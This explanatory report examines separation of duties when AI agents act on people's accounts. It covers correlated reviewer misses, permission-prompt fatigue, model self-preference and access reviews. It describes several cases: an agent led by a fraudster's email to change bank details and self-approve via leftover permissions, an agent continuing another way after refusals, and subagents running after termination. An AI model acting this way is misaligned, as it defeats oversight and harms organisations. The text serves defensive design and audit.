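Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability $p$. In the payment case, the first is the clerk or agent who prepares the request and should have spotted the error, and the second is the supervisor. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. Then

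$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each checker misses 5% of faults ($p=0.05$), both miss 0.25% of faults when their misses are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$) and about 2.6% when $\rho=0.5$, roughly ten times as many. Once the first checker has missed a fault, the chance that the second misses it too is $p+\rho(1-p)$, which is 5% with no correlation and 52.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

If the checkers miss faults at different rates, the formula becomes

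$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Both versions average over all faults, but a supplier who writes a hostile invoice can search for wording that gets past both checkers. Both also leave out false alarms, so a supervisor who refused every payment would get a perfect score. They treat the miss rates as fixed, although a supervisor may read less carefully after fifty requests, or because someone else has supposedly already checked.

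People's mistakes are correlated too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had programmers write the same program independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 24 of the versions sometimes failed, and that they failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. Programmers with similar training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. A model reviewer should therefore be compared with real colleagues, whose judgements are only partly independent.

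### Approving your own agent's actions

The permission prompts that coding agents show their own users are evidence of how carefully people read an agent's requests when there are many of them, although these prompts don't separate duties.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

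Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

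The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the 86% miss rate is far higher than the 5% in the example above. Two people who each missed 86% of dangerous commands would both miss about 75% of them, even if their misses were independent.

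Developers' own accounts suggest a similar problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The sample wasn't random, and heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

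Some prompts give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, does not show what the script does.

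Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but it also tells them what the agent intends to do. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve without careful review four of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

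*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent continued another way.

### Reviewing somebody else's agent

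The 86% miss rate shouldn't be applied to the supervisor, or to Bob in the code-review example, because he didn't start the agent, he sees a finished piece of work, and he may get far fewer requests.

The second approver may still become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests over about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute more to longer queues than to longer reading.

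In the same repositories, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller either.

The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to rule this out. They argue that habit explains the rise in approvals because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code would also attract fewer comments. Some of the reviewers may also have started the agents themselves, so not every approval in the data necessarily came from a second person.

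*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-written code than over human-written code. This is some evidence that reviewers still put in effort. The extra discussion could mean that they read AI-written code closely, or that it needs more explaining.

The volume of code is a problem in any case. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and just over half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. If a company asks its senior engineers to sign off every AI-assisted change, as Amazon's retail business reportedly did, they will face the same difficulties when reviewing other people's changes.

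Neither study of pull requests planted known faults, so neither measured how often a second person misses one. An organisation could measure this by adding a few harmless faults to its own review queue, much as Anthropic did with commands.

### Do different models miss the same faults?

When the second approver is a model, an obvious precaution is to use a different model from the one that did the work. This helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

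In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them.

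*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in an October 2026 test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

These studies measure whether models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. The joint-miss formula depends instead on how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

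Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Together, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two models with that correlation are worth 1.4, so the second model's approval adds less than half a vote. People's judgements also overlapped, but much less. Across Kohli's three datasets, ten human labellers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

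Using models from different companies made little difference in this test. The correlation between two models from the same family was only about 0.05 higher than between two from different families, and the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found lower correlations among ten open-weight judges, whose combined votes were worth 3.5 independent ones. It also gives a more direct estimate of the effect of changing the model. Two copies of a model that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

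Both papers used tasks only loosely related to approving changes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, came closer by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Other combinations of runs gave lower figures, but every mixed pair found at least 44.7%, more than any Claude pair.

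GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model, since the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song also couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against Claude's original output. The counts for the main mixed pair imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses.

The table applies these correlations to two reviewers who each miss 5% of faults. The original tasks had much higher error rates, so the last column is only illustrative.

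| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Different models, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.24 | 1.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, from the counts in Song | 0.31 | 1.7% |
| Copies with different training seeds, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.36 to 0.39 | 2.0% to 2.1% |
| Average pair, in Kohli | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Kohli | 0.60 | 3.1% |

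On these figures, switching from a near-copy to a different model removes roughly a third of the joint misses. That is a useful reduction, but it leaves more than five times as many joint misses as full independence would.

Most of these models are a generation or more old. Newer ones should miss fewer faults, but if Kim and colleagues' finding still holds, their remaining misses may overlap more. If the miss rate fell to 1% and the correlation rose to 0.6, two reviewers would both miss about 0.6% of faults. That is a much lower rate than for any pair in the table, but the second reviewer would catch only four in ten of the faults the first missed.

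### Do models favour their own work?

A reviewer might also be too generous to its own work, which matters if Copilot's approval can count towards the approvals required for a change that Copilot wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using programming problems with hidden tests that show whether a judgement is correct. Twelve models wrote programs and then judged whether each program would pass each test.

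When a program had failed a test, most of the twelve models were more likely to say it had passed if they had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to make this mistake about its own programs as about those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely. Four models showed no clear difference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so its ratio is probably high partly because it rarely made this mistake about other models' programs.

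A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it again when it checks the program, so apparent self-preference need not be favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate repeated error from favouritism by controlling for each judge's ability to handle the material. This removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on one set of mathematics problems, but seven of eleven models still showed a significant self-preference on a general-knowledge test.

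The newest studies also disagree. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) found that every model judging answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it, even when it didn't know who had written the answer. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (October 2026), Żatuchin reanalysed 21,828 choices by five older models and found no detectable preference for a model's own writing. Żatuchin also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own work and nine were harder on it.

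Żatuchin found that models preferred text written by any model to text written by people. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time, whereas people did so 36% of the time. If this preference extends to code or payment requests, a reviewer model from another company might still be too easily persuaded by an agent's explanation.

A model's approval of its own work is least reliable when the work is wrong, whether the model is biased towards that work or repeats its own misunderstanding. The cause matters little for separation of duties, but it matters more when choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's name can't correct a misunderstanding.

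Having the model review its work in a new conversation may be a simple fix for one version of the problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code patches and then rated them, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The ratings ranked a correct patch above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% to 92% of the time in the same conversation. In one test, reviewing in the same conversation also made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a hostile instruction. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference by itself.

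An agent should therefore never make and approve a change in the same session. But a fresh session may do little more than remove this bias. In Song's experiment, it improved the review only slightly, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Do different instructions or information help?

Rewording the instructions seems to do very little to make the models' judgements more independent. When Kohli rephrased the prompt or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine models were still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

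Changing what the reviewer sees is more promising. Anthropic's automated check, a model that decides whether to block Claude Code's actions, receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic found that adding this material made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Leaving it out also stops hostile instructions in files from reaching the check directly. However, the check sometimes can't distinguish details the agent found in genuine records from ones it made up.

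Giving a reviewer less information doesn't always help. When Song withheld the original request from reviewers, two weaker models improved slightly, but GPT-5.4 didn't.

Sometimes a reviewer needs information that isn't in the work. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which models reviewed Python functions that each contained one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, the reviewing model criticised something else and declared the function correct. Adding models from other companies didn't remove the pattern. The paper favours executable specifications, which are tests that define what the software must do.

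*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also supports adding a different kind of check. When it replaced one of seven model judges with a signal from a separate verification process, the panel became more accurate, although its measured independence didn't clearly change. A check can therefore be useful without lowering the average correlation, as long as it is right when the other judges are closely divided.

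A supervisor's agent that checks the delivery record can catch an error that rereading the invoice would miss, even if both the supervisor's and the clerk's agents use the same model. This fits the 1987 workshop's preference for checks that use different methods.

### Are model reviewers better than people?

The case for model reviewers is strongest where people review badly. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check's performance did not change with session length.

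Anthropic's counts also show what would have happened if the testers and the automated check had both been required to approve each command. The testers let through 910 of the 1,053 commands, the automated check let through 116, and both let through 110 (10.4%). If their misses had been unrelated, both would have let through about 9.5%, so the correlation was only about 0.09. The testers' judgements were almost completely independent of the automated check's, but this helped little because the testers rarely noticed anything. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

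The model's advantage may be smaller on less obvious dangers. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, Anthropic's check missed 17%. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review of critical infrastructure. That advice depends on reviewers being careful, and people were clicking through permission prompts long before agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often don't understand such prompts and pay less attention to warnings they have seen repeatedly.

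Models can also read material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They credited several AI reviewers with opening the authors' code and finding errors in it, and one scientist remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have looked there. Another scientist checked two of the AI reviewers' points by asking Claude Code, which shows that a human second opinion can turn into another model's opinion.

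Thorough reading doesn't always produce useful advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions but only 16.6% of those from AI agents. Adoption rates don't measure accuracy, because developers can wrongly ignore good suggestions. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

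A person may therefore add more by reading what the model found than by repeating its search. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Haiku, the smallest model, accepted 28 of these patches at one setting, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the task didn't require the behaviour in question. Bob could have stopped those 16 patches by reading the comments and disagreeing with the approval, but a rule that counts only the model's approval would have let them through.

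## What can access reviews and audits still establish?

In an access review, a reviewer checks everything each account can do and removes permissions its holder no longer needs, whereas a supervisor approving payments sees only one request at a time. Organisations usually discover through these reviews that one person has acquired access to both halves of a divided task. The procedure stays the same when agents use the accounts, but its results become weaker evidence.

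### How a review works

PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) is a useful guide because it covers both what reviewers must do and what auditors then check. PCI SSC is the payment-card industry's security standards council. Since 31 March 2025 it has required businesses under the standard to review all user accounts at least every six months. A typical review has five steps:

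1. An administrator exports a list of accounts and permissions from each system, often with the date each permission was last used.
2. The account holder's manager, or the owner of the data, confirms or rejects each permission. PCI SSC's test is whether the access is still appropriate for the person's job.
3. Someone searches for forbidden combinations, such as permission both to request and to approve payments.
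4. Administrators remove the rejected permissions and the accounts of people who have left.
5. The organisation keeps the reviewers' decisions and management's acknowledgement that the remaining access is appropriate. An assessor later reads these documents and interviews the people responsible.

The card standard's rule on reviews doesn't mention the third step, which organisations add to enforce separation of duties.

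Even after a careful review, people hold more permissions than they need at any given moment. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), enterprises settled for granting permissions by role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. A purchasing officer therefore always has all the permissions the job sometimes requires, and the organisation relies on the officer to use them sensibly.

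### One employee and four tools

Microsoft warns that permissions that seem harmless in each system can together allow actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Its example is an agent connected to email, files, ticketing and a code repository. Suppose Carol, who works in finance support, uses those four tools. Her company requires two people to change a supplier's bank details. One edits the supplier list, and the other approves a ticket for the change. The ticketing system opens the ticket automatically when a supplier emails.

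| Tool | What Carol's account can do | Why she has the permission | When she last used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read and send her own messages | Everyone has it | Today |
| Shared files | Edit the supplier list, including bank details | Her previous job | 14 months ago |
| Ticketing | Approve changes to suppliers' details | Holiday cover for a colleague | Never |
| Code repository | Run the script that copies the list into the payment system | Her current job | Last week |

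Carol can both edit the list and approve the change, so the two-user condition already fails. Each permission looks modest to the person who runs that system, and neither system can detect the conflict alone because each holds only one of the two permissions. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of controls for US government systems that many other organisations also use, warns that violations of separation of duties can span systems. To find this one, someone has to merge the two systems' permission lists and match Carol's accounts.

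Now suppose Carol connects an agent to all four tools using her own logins and asks it to deal with the supplier queries in her inbox.

1. The agent reads an email that gives a new bank account number for a supplier. A fraudster sent it.
2. The agent changes the number in the supplier list.
3. It finds the ticket that the email opened and approves it as Carol. The ticketing system has the supplier as the requester and Carol as the approver, so its check for self-approval passes.
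4. It runs the script, and the payment system has the new number within minutes.

The supplier's next payment goes to the fraudster, even if a clerk and a supervisor both compare the invoice with the order.

Carol could have fallen for the same email, but to act on it she would have had to remember one permission from her old job and another she had never used. She would more likely have forwarded the message to whoever now maintains the list. The agent looks for a way to finish the task and finds both permissions available. Microsoft gives no figures for how often agents use permissions their users had forgotten, so the size of this risk is uncertain.

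### What the next reviewer sees

At the next review, all four lists include Carol but not the agent. Her manager can truthfully confirm that Carol still works there, but the lists don't show that anything else can use her accounts.

The usage dates are now misleading too. Before Carol connected the agent, a reviewer might have concluded from them that she didn't need two of her permissions, and removed both. Now the dates show that her account used both last week, so a reviewer who removes only idle permissions will keep them, even though they are dangerous together.

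Even before agents, usage was an imperfect guide to which permissions people need. An accountant may need the permission to close the year's books only once a year, so a reviewer may wrongly remove it as unused. The accountant then notices and asks for it back. But when an agent's activity leads a reviewer to keep a permission that Carol doesn't need, nobody has a reason to complain.

The dates can still help a reviewer who looks for changes. If Carol's account starts using a permission it hasn't used in 14 months, her manager should ask why. Monitoring for unusual account activity, such as logins at odd hours, is a control in NIST's catalogue and might also reveal an agent. This works best soon after the agent starts, because its activity gradually becomes the account's normal pattern.

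A deeper problem is that reviewers apply the wrong test. Under the PCI SSC standard, they check a person's account against the person's job. They check an application's account against the application's function, at intervals the organisation sets through a risk analysis. When an agent borrows Carol's account, reviewers check the account against her job without asking what the agent needs. Her job may justify running the script, but the agent doesn't need to run it to answer supplier queries.

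### How hard is it to find forbidden combinations?

Software can do the third step of the review, but its speed depends on what it checks. To test the static condition for a task that needs $k$ users, the direct method combines the permissions of each group of $k-1$ users. For 1,000 users, that means 1,000 checks when $k=2$, 499,500 when $k=3$ and about 166 million when $k=4$.

Li and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete. A single offending group proves that a system is unsafe and is quick to check, but proving that a system is safe means ruling out every such group. Their proof relates the problem to set covering, a well-known hard problem of deciding whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on a list. Here each user's permissions form a set, and the permissions the task needs are the list.

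This result matters less in practice because the running time of a straightforward method grows exponentially only in $k$, the number of people required, which is two or three in most policies. A computer can easily check half a million pairs.

Many organisations use a quicker check based on roles. They declare certain roles mutually exclusive, meaning nobody may hold both, so the software only has to count each user's conflicting roles. This is fast however many people the task needs.

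In Li and colleagues' purchasing example, members of Engineering and Quality can place orders, Warehouse can confirm deliveries, Accounting can record invoices and Finance can authorise payments. No one may hold more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles, and no one in Finance may belong to Engineering or Quality. Under these rules, completing a purchase takes at least three people, and nobody can both order goods and authorise payment for them.

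But the guarantee depends on which permissions each role contains. Suppose an administrator lets Engineering authorise payments so that engineers can settle small bills. Carl, who belongs only to Engineering, can now order goods and pay for them, but he still passes the check because he has only one role.

Li and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of exclusions guarantees the policy, whoever holds the roles, is also coNP-complete. This is true even when the policy requires only two users and each exclusion covers just two roles. They suggest using SAT solvers, which are programs for solving logic problems and often work well in practice. The organisation needs to repeat this check only when it changes the policy, the exclusions or the permissions in a role, not whenever someone joins. An auditor who receives a clean report on exclusive roles should also ask which permissions each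 role contains and when they last changed.

Agents create a different difficulty, because both methods take a list of accounts as their input. If one agent can use Alice's account in Finance and Bob's in Engineering, each account passes. The remedy is to give every decision-maker a row of their own. For a decision-maker $d$ who can act through the accounts $A(d)$, the roles to check are

$$\mathrm{roles}(d)=\bigcup_{a\in A(d)}\mathrm{roles}(a).$$

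The shared agent now has both Finance and Engineering, so it fails the check. The check is still quick, and exclusions that guaranteed the policy for users also guarantee it for decision-makers, because the proof doesn't depend on what a "user" is. But the organisation has to find out $A(d)$ for each decision-maker $d$ before it can run the check.

### What connecting agents across systems adds

An agent that has only Carol's accounts can't get any permission she couldn't get herself, but connecting it to other agents can give her access she didn't have. If the payroll team has an agent that carries out requests from Carol's agent, she can change payroll records by asking her own agent, even though her account has no payroll permission. If Carol's agent also passes on requests from 200 colleagues' agents, those colleagues can reach payroll too.

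A computer can easily work out who can reach what by following the links from one agent to the next, if it has a record of which agents act on requests from which others. The permission lists that systems export don't contain that record.

One agent may also appear in several lists under different names. Roy Katmor's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an agent that sets up new employees in the HR, payroll and ticketing systems, among others. The agent may use an OAuth token for one system, an API key or service account for another, and a borrowed human account for a third. A review of employees' accounts would include only the borrowed account, under the employee's name. Katmor runs Orchid, an identity-security company with an interest in the problem, but the example shows why reviewing one type of account at a time isn't enough.

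The six-month interval between reviews is another weakness. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that existing access management was built for people with stable roles and fairly predictable access patterns. Some agents exist only briefly, so an organisation could start and stop hundreds of them between two reviews. Microsoft recommends using tools that analyse permissions in combination and requiring fresh approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially.

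Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a scheme that keeps a history of an agent's session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions as the agent works. It could stop Carol's agent from approving the ticket after editing the list. But if the history covers only one session, the agent could edit the list in one session and approve the ticket in another.

### Does "individual" include an agent?

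An organisation might try to satisfy a two-person rule with two agents, or with an agent and a person. Whether an auditor should accept this depends partly on how the control is worded.

NIST's separation-of-duties control, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to set permissions that support the separation. AC-3(2) requires it to enforce dual authorisation for the commands or actions it selects. NIST's discussion of AC-3(2) calls this two-person control and describes it as "the approval of two authorized individuals".

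NIST mentions software explicitly when it wants a control to cover it. AC-6, on least privilege, applies to "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", which describes Carol's agent well. The other two controls refer only to an "individual", which suggests that they mean a person. The purpose of AC-3(2) also supports this reading, because NIST presents it as a defence against insiders and advises organisations to consider rotating the duties to make collusion harder.

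There is some support for reading separation of duties broadly enough to include agents. NIST's discussion of AC-5 refers to dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", and an agent can fill a role. Jing reports that Microsoft's cloud guidance recommends using several agents where compliance requires a boundary, such as one to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. This may be a useful check, but *AI Security Priorities* argues that having one agent act and another review provides a weaker guarantee than having two people do so. An organisation that relies on two agents would struggle to show that it has met AC-3(2) as NIST describes it.

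Borrowed credentials also make AC-6 hard to satisfy. NIST applies least privilege to processes as well as people, so an agent should have no more access than its own task requires. An agent using Carol's full login has all the access her job requires, plus any left over from her previous job.

The payment-card standard distinguishes people from software more consistently. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines an account as something that identifies "an individual or process". When a person logs in with an application's account, the standard requires that management approve this and that every action be traceable to one user. WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard, says the objective is to make all such actions "attributable to an individual person".

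The rule closest to the reverse case, where software uses a person's account, covers security tokens, smart cards and certificates. The organisation must assign each one to a single user and ensure that only that user can use it. Lending Carol's certificate to her agent breaks this rule if the agent counts as a separate user, but not if it is just software she is operating, like her browser. The rule's wording doesn't make clear which applies, but the standard's introduction to these requirements supports the stricter reading. It says that each person or process should have a unique identity so that others can tell them apart, which is impossible when Carol and her agent share one.

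PCI SSC has since addressed agents directly in its *AI Principles*, which states that AI systems "are not human individuals" and cannot take on responsibility. They are therefore unsuitable for giving management-level approvals or serving as key custodians, who look after cryptographic keys. An agent may provide input to an approval decision and carry it out afterwards. It should have its own credentials, which the organisation can track and revoke, and one human should be responsible for its actions.

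PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists these principles among the council's work for 2025. They are guidance, so an assessor can't fail a business merely for departing from them. The council also invited comments on the standard itself in June and July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. It could use those comments to make the standard's wording clearer.

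### What can an auditor conclude?

Suppose an auditor selects 25 payments and finds that the requester and approver of each payment used different accounts. Before agents, this was good evidence that two people took part. Now the auditor also needs to know whether an agent could use either account on the day of the payment.

If no agent could use the requester's or approver's account when a payment was requested and approved, the evidence is as good as it was before agents. If an agent could use only the requester's account, the approver was still a separate person. If an agent could use the approver's account, the auditor needs more evidence, such as the agent's own records or the approver's explanation of why the payment was acceptable. A current list of agents isn't enough to determine which case applies, because the relevant agent may have been removed before the audit.

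An agent can also weaken the evidence that a review provides. A manager who has to confirm 300 permissions may ask an agent to do it in a signed-in browser. The file would then show management's acknowledgement even though no manager had considered the permissions. Under PCI SSC's principles, an agent shouldn't give this kind of approval. Assessors already have to interview the people responsible for reviews, so they could pick a few permissions and ask the manager why each was necessary.

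COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) covers part of this in its guidance for accountants. COSO is a private-sector body whose framework companies widely use for controls over financial reporting. The guidance recommends that each AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. Its examples include an agent that gathers ledger data, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up work and prepares a package for review.

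COSO doesn't repeat the established guidance on segregation of duties in accounting systems, but notes that those controls "remain necessary". That is true, but organisations must still work out for themselves what happens to an account-based control when an agent uses a person's account. COSO's publication also isn't binding. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's authoritative frameworks from guidance like this, which helps organisations apply them.

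Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* highlights a recommendation that companies keep an inventory of their uses of generative AI and map each relevant use to the business processes and key controls it affects. The auditor with the 25 payments could then ask for a list of every agent involved in requesting or approving payments, instead of trying to infer them from account names.

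### What a review would have to list

To cover decision-makers as well as accounts, a review needs at least four facts about each agent. The table gives examples for Carol's agent, a smaller agent it started, and the assistant Alice and Bob share in the purchasing department.

| Agent | Sponsor | Accounts it can use | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox assistant | Carol | Carol's email, files, ticketing and code repository | 31 March 2027 |
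| Search agent started by the inbox assistant | Carol | Carol's files | When the inbox assistant stops |
| Purchasing assistant | Alice | Alice's and Bob's purchasing accounts | 31 January 2027 |

In the third row, one agent can both order goods and authorise payment, a problem that the account list doesn't show. The first row prompts a reviewer to ask why an assistant that answers email can approve changes to suppliers' details.

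The second row is there because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it has started. Reid and colleagues describe smaller agents that keep running, unseen, after someone terminates the agent that launched them. The list should therefore include these smaller agents, or at least record that they must stop when the agent that launched them does.

The sponsor should be one person, as PCI SSC recommends, and the organisation should reassign or stop the agent when that person leaves. Shared agents need more care, because Bob may withdraw the purchasing assistant's access to his account while Alice still has a legitimate use for it. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme for a similar case, called VERA, which keeps access to a shared agent open as long as at least one independent authorisation remains.

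An end date matters because temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, as Microsoft points out. NIST similarly provides for systems to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically after a set period, rather than whenever an administrator gets round to it. The organisation should keep expired rows, since an auditor may need to know which agents could use an account several months earlier.

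The third column is the hardest to fill in. Administrators can often get a list of OAuth grants and API keys from each service. No such list exists for agents that inherit a login from a terminal or a signed-in browser, so the reviewer has to ask employees which agents they use and inspect their machines where possible. Some people will forget an agent or prefer not to mention it, so the reviewer can't assume the column is complete.

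Help Net Security reports that Katmor would also record each agent's purpose and its observed behaviour, so reviewers can compare the two. Reviewers would then see that Carol's assistant, which was approved for answering queries, had changed a supplier's bank details.

The first reviewer could have prevented that change by removing Carol's two leftover permissions, even without any record of the agent. An agent using a person's login can do only what that account can still do, so routinely removing permissions people no longer need also restricts agents the reviewer doesn't know about.

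## Do separate agent identities restore the separation?

If Carol's agent had its own identity instead of using her logins, the company could let Carol run the script that updates the payment system but not let the agent run it. Services could also record whether Carol or the agent made each request. Two designs offer this, and they differ in whose name goes on the request.

### An account for the agent, or a token with two names

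In one design, the agent logs in with its own account and permissions. *Agent Identity in Tokens*, from the login software vendor Auth0, describes a version in which the agent is the subject of the access token and no user is included. This suits an agent that doesn't work for anyone in particular, such as one that matches invoices overnight.

The other design is delegation. The user remains the token's subject, and the agent's name goes in a separate actor field, `act`. The service can then apply the user's permissions along with any tighter limits on the agent.

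RFC 8693 introduced the actor field but left much of its use open. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a fuller format. Suppose Alice's assistant passes an order to a second agent, which submits it to the purchasing system. The token has the same five fields as an impersonation token, with Alice as the subject, and adds these:

| Field | Meaning | Value in this case |
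|---|---|---|
| sub_profile | what kind of party the subject is | user |
| act.sub | who is making the request | the ordering agent |
| act.iss | the authority responsible for that name | the company's login system |
| act.sub_profile | what kind of party the actor is | ai_agent |
| act.act.sub | who acted before the current actor | Alice's assistant |
| act.act.iss | the authority responsible for that name | the company's login system |
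| act.act.sub_profile | what kind of party that was | ai_agent |
| cnf | a fingerprint of the key the current actor must use | the ordering agent's key |

The latest actor is always outermost, with earlier actors nested inside it. McGuinness's March 2026 text allows up to five levels. If the assistant had submitted the order itself, the token would have only one level.

### How an agent gets a delegation token

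*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed adding the agent to OAuth's existing consent step. The first five steps below follow that proposal. The sixth uses RFC 8693's token exchange with McGuinness's rules.

1. Alice's application opens the login system's consent page in her browser. The request includes the assistant's identifier.
2. The login system checks that it recognises the assistant, signs Alice in and shows her the application, the agent and the permissions they want.
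3. If Alice agrees, the login system returns a single-use code that is valid only for her, that application and that assistant.
4. The application sends the code back along with an agent token, which the assistant obtained earlier to prove its own identity.
5. The login system checks that the agent token belongs to the agent Alice approved. It then issues a token with Alice as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
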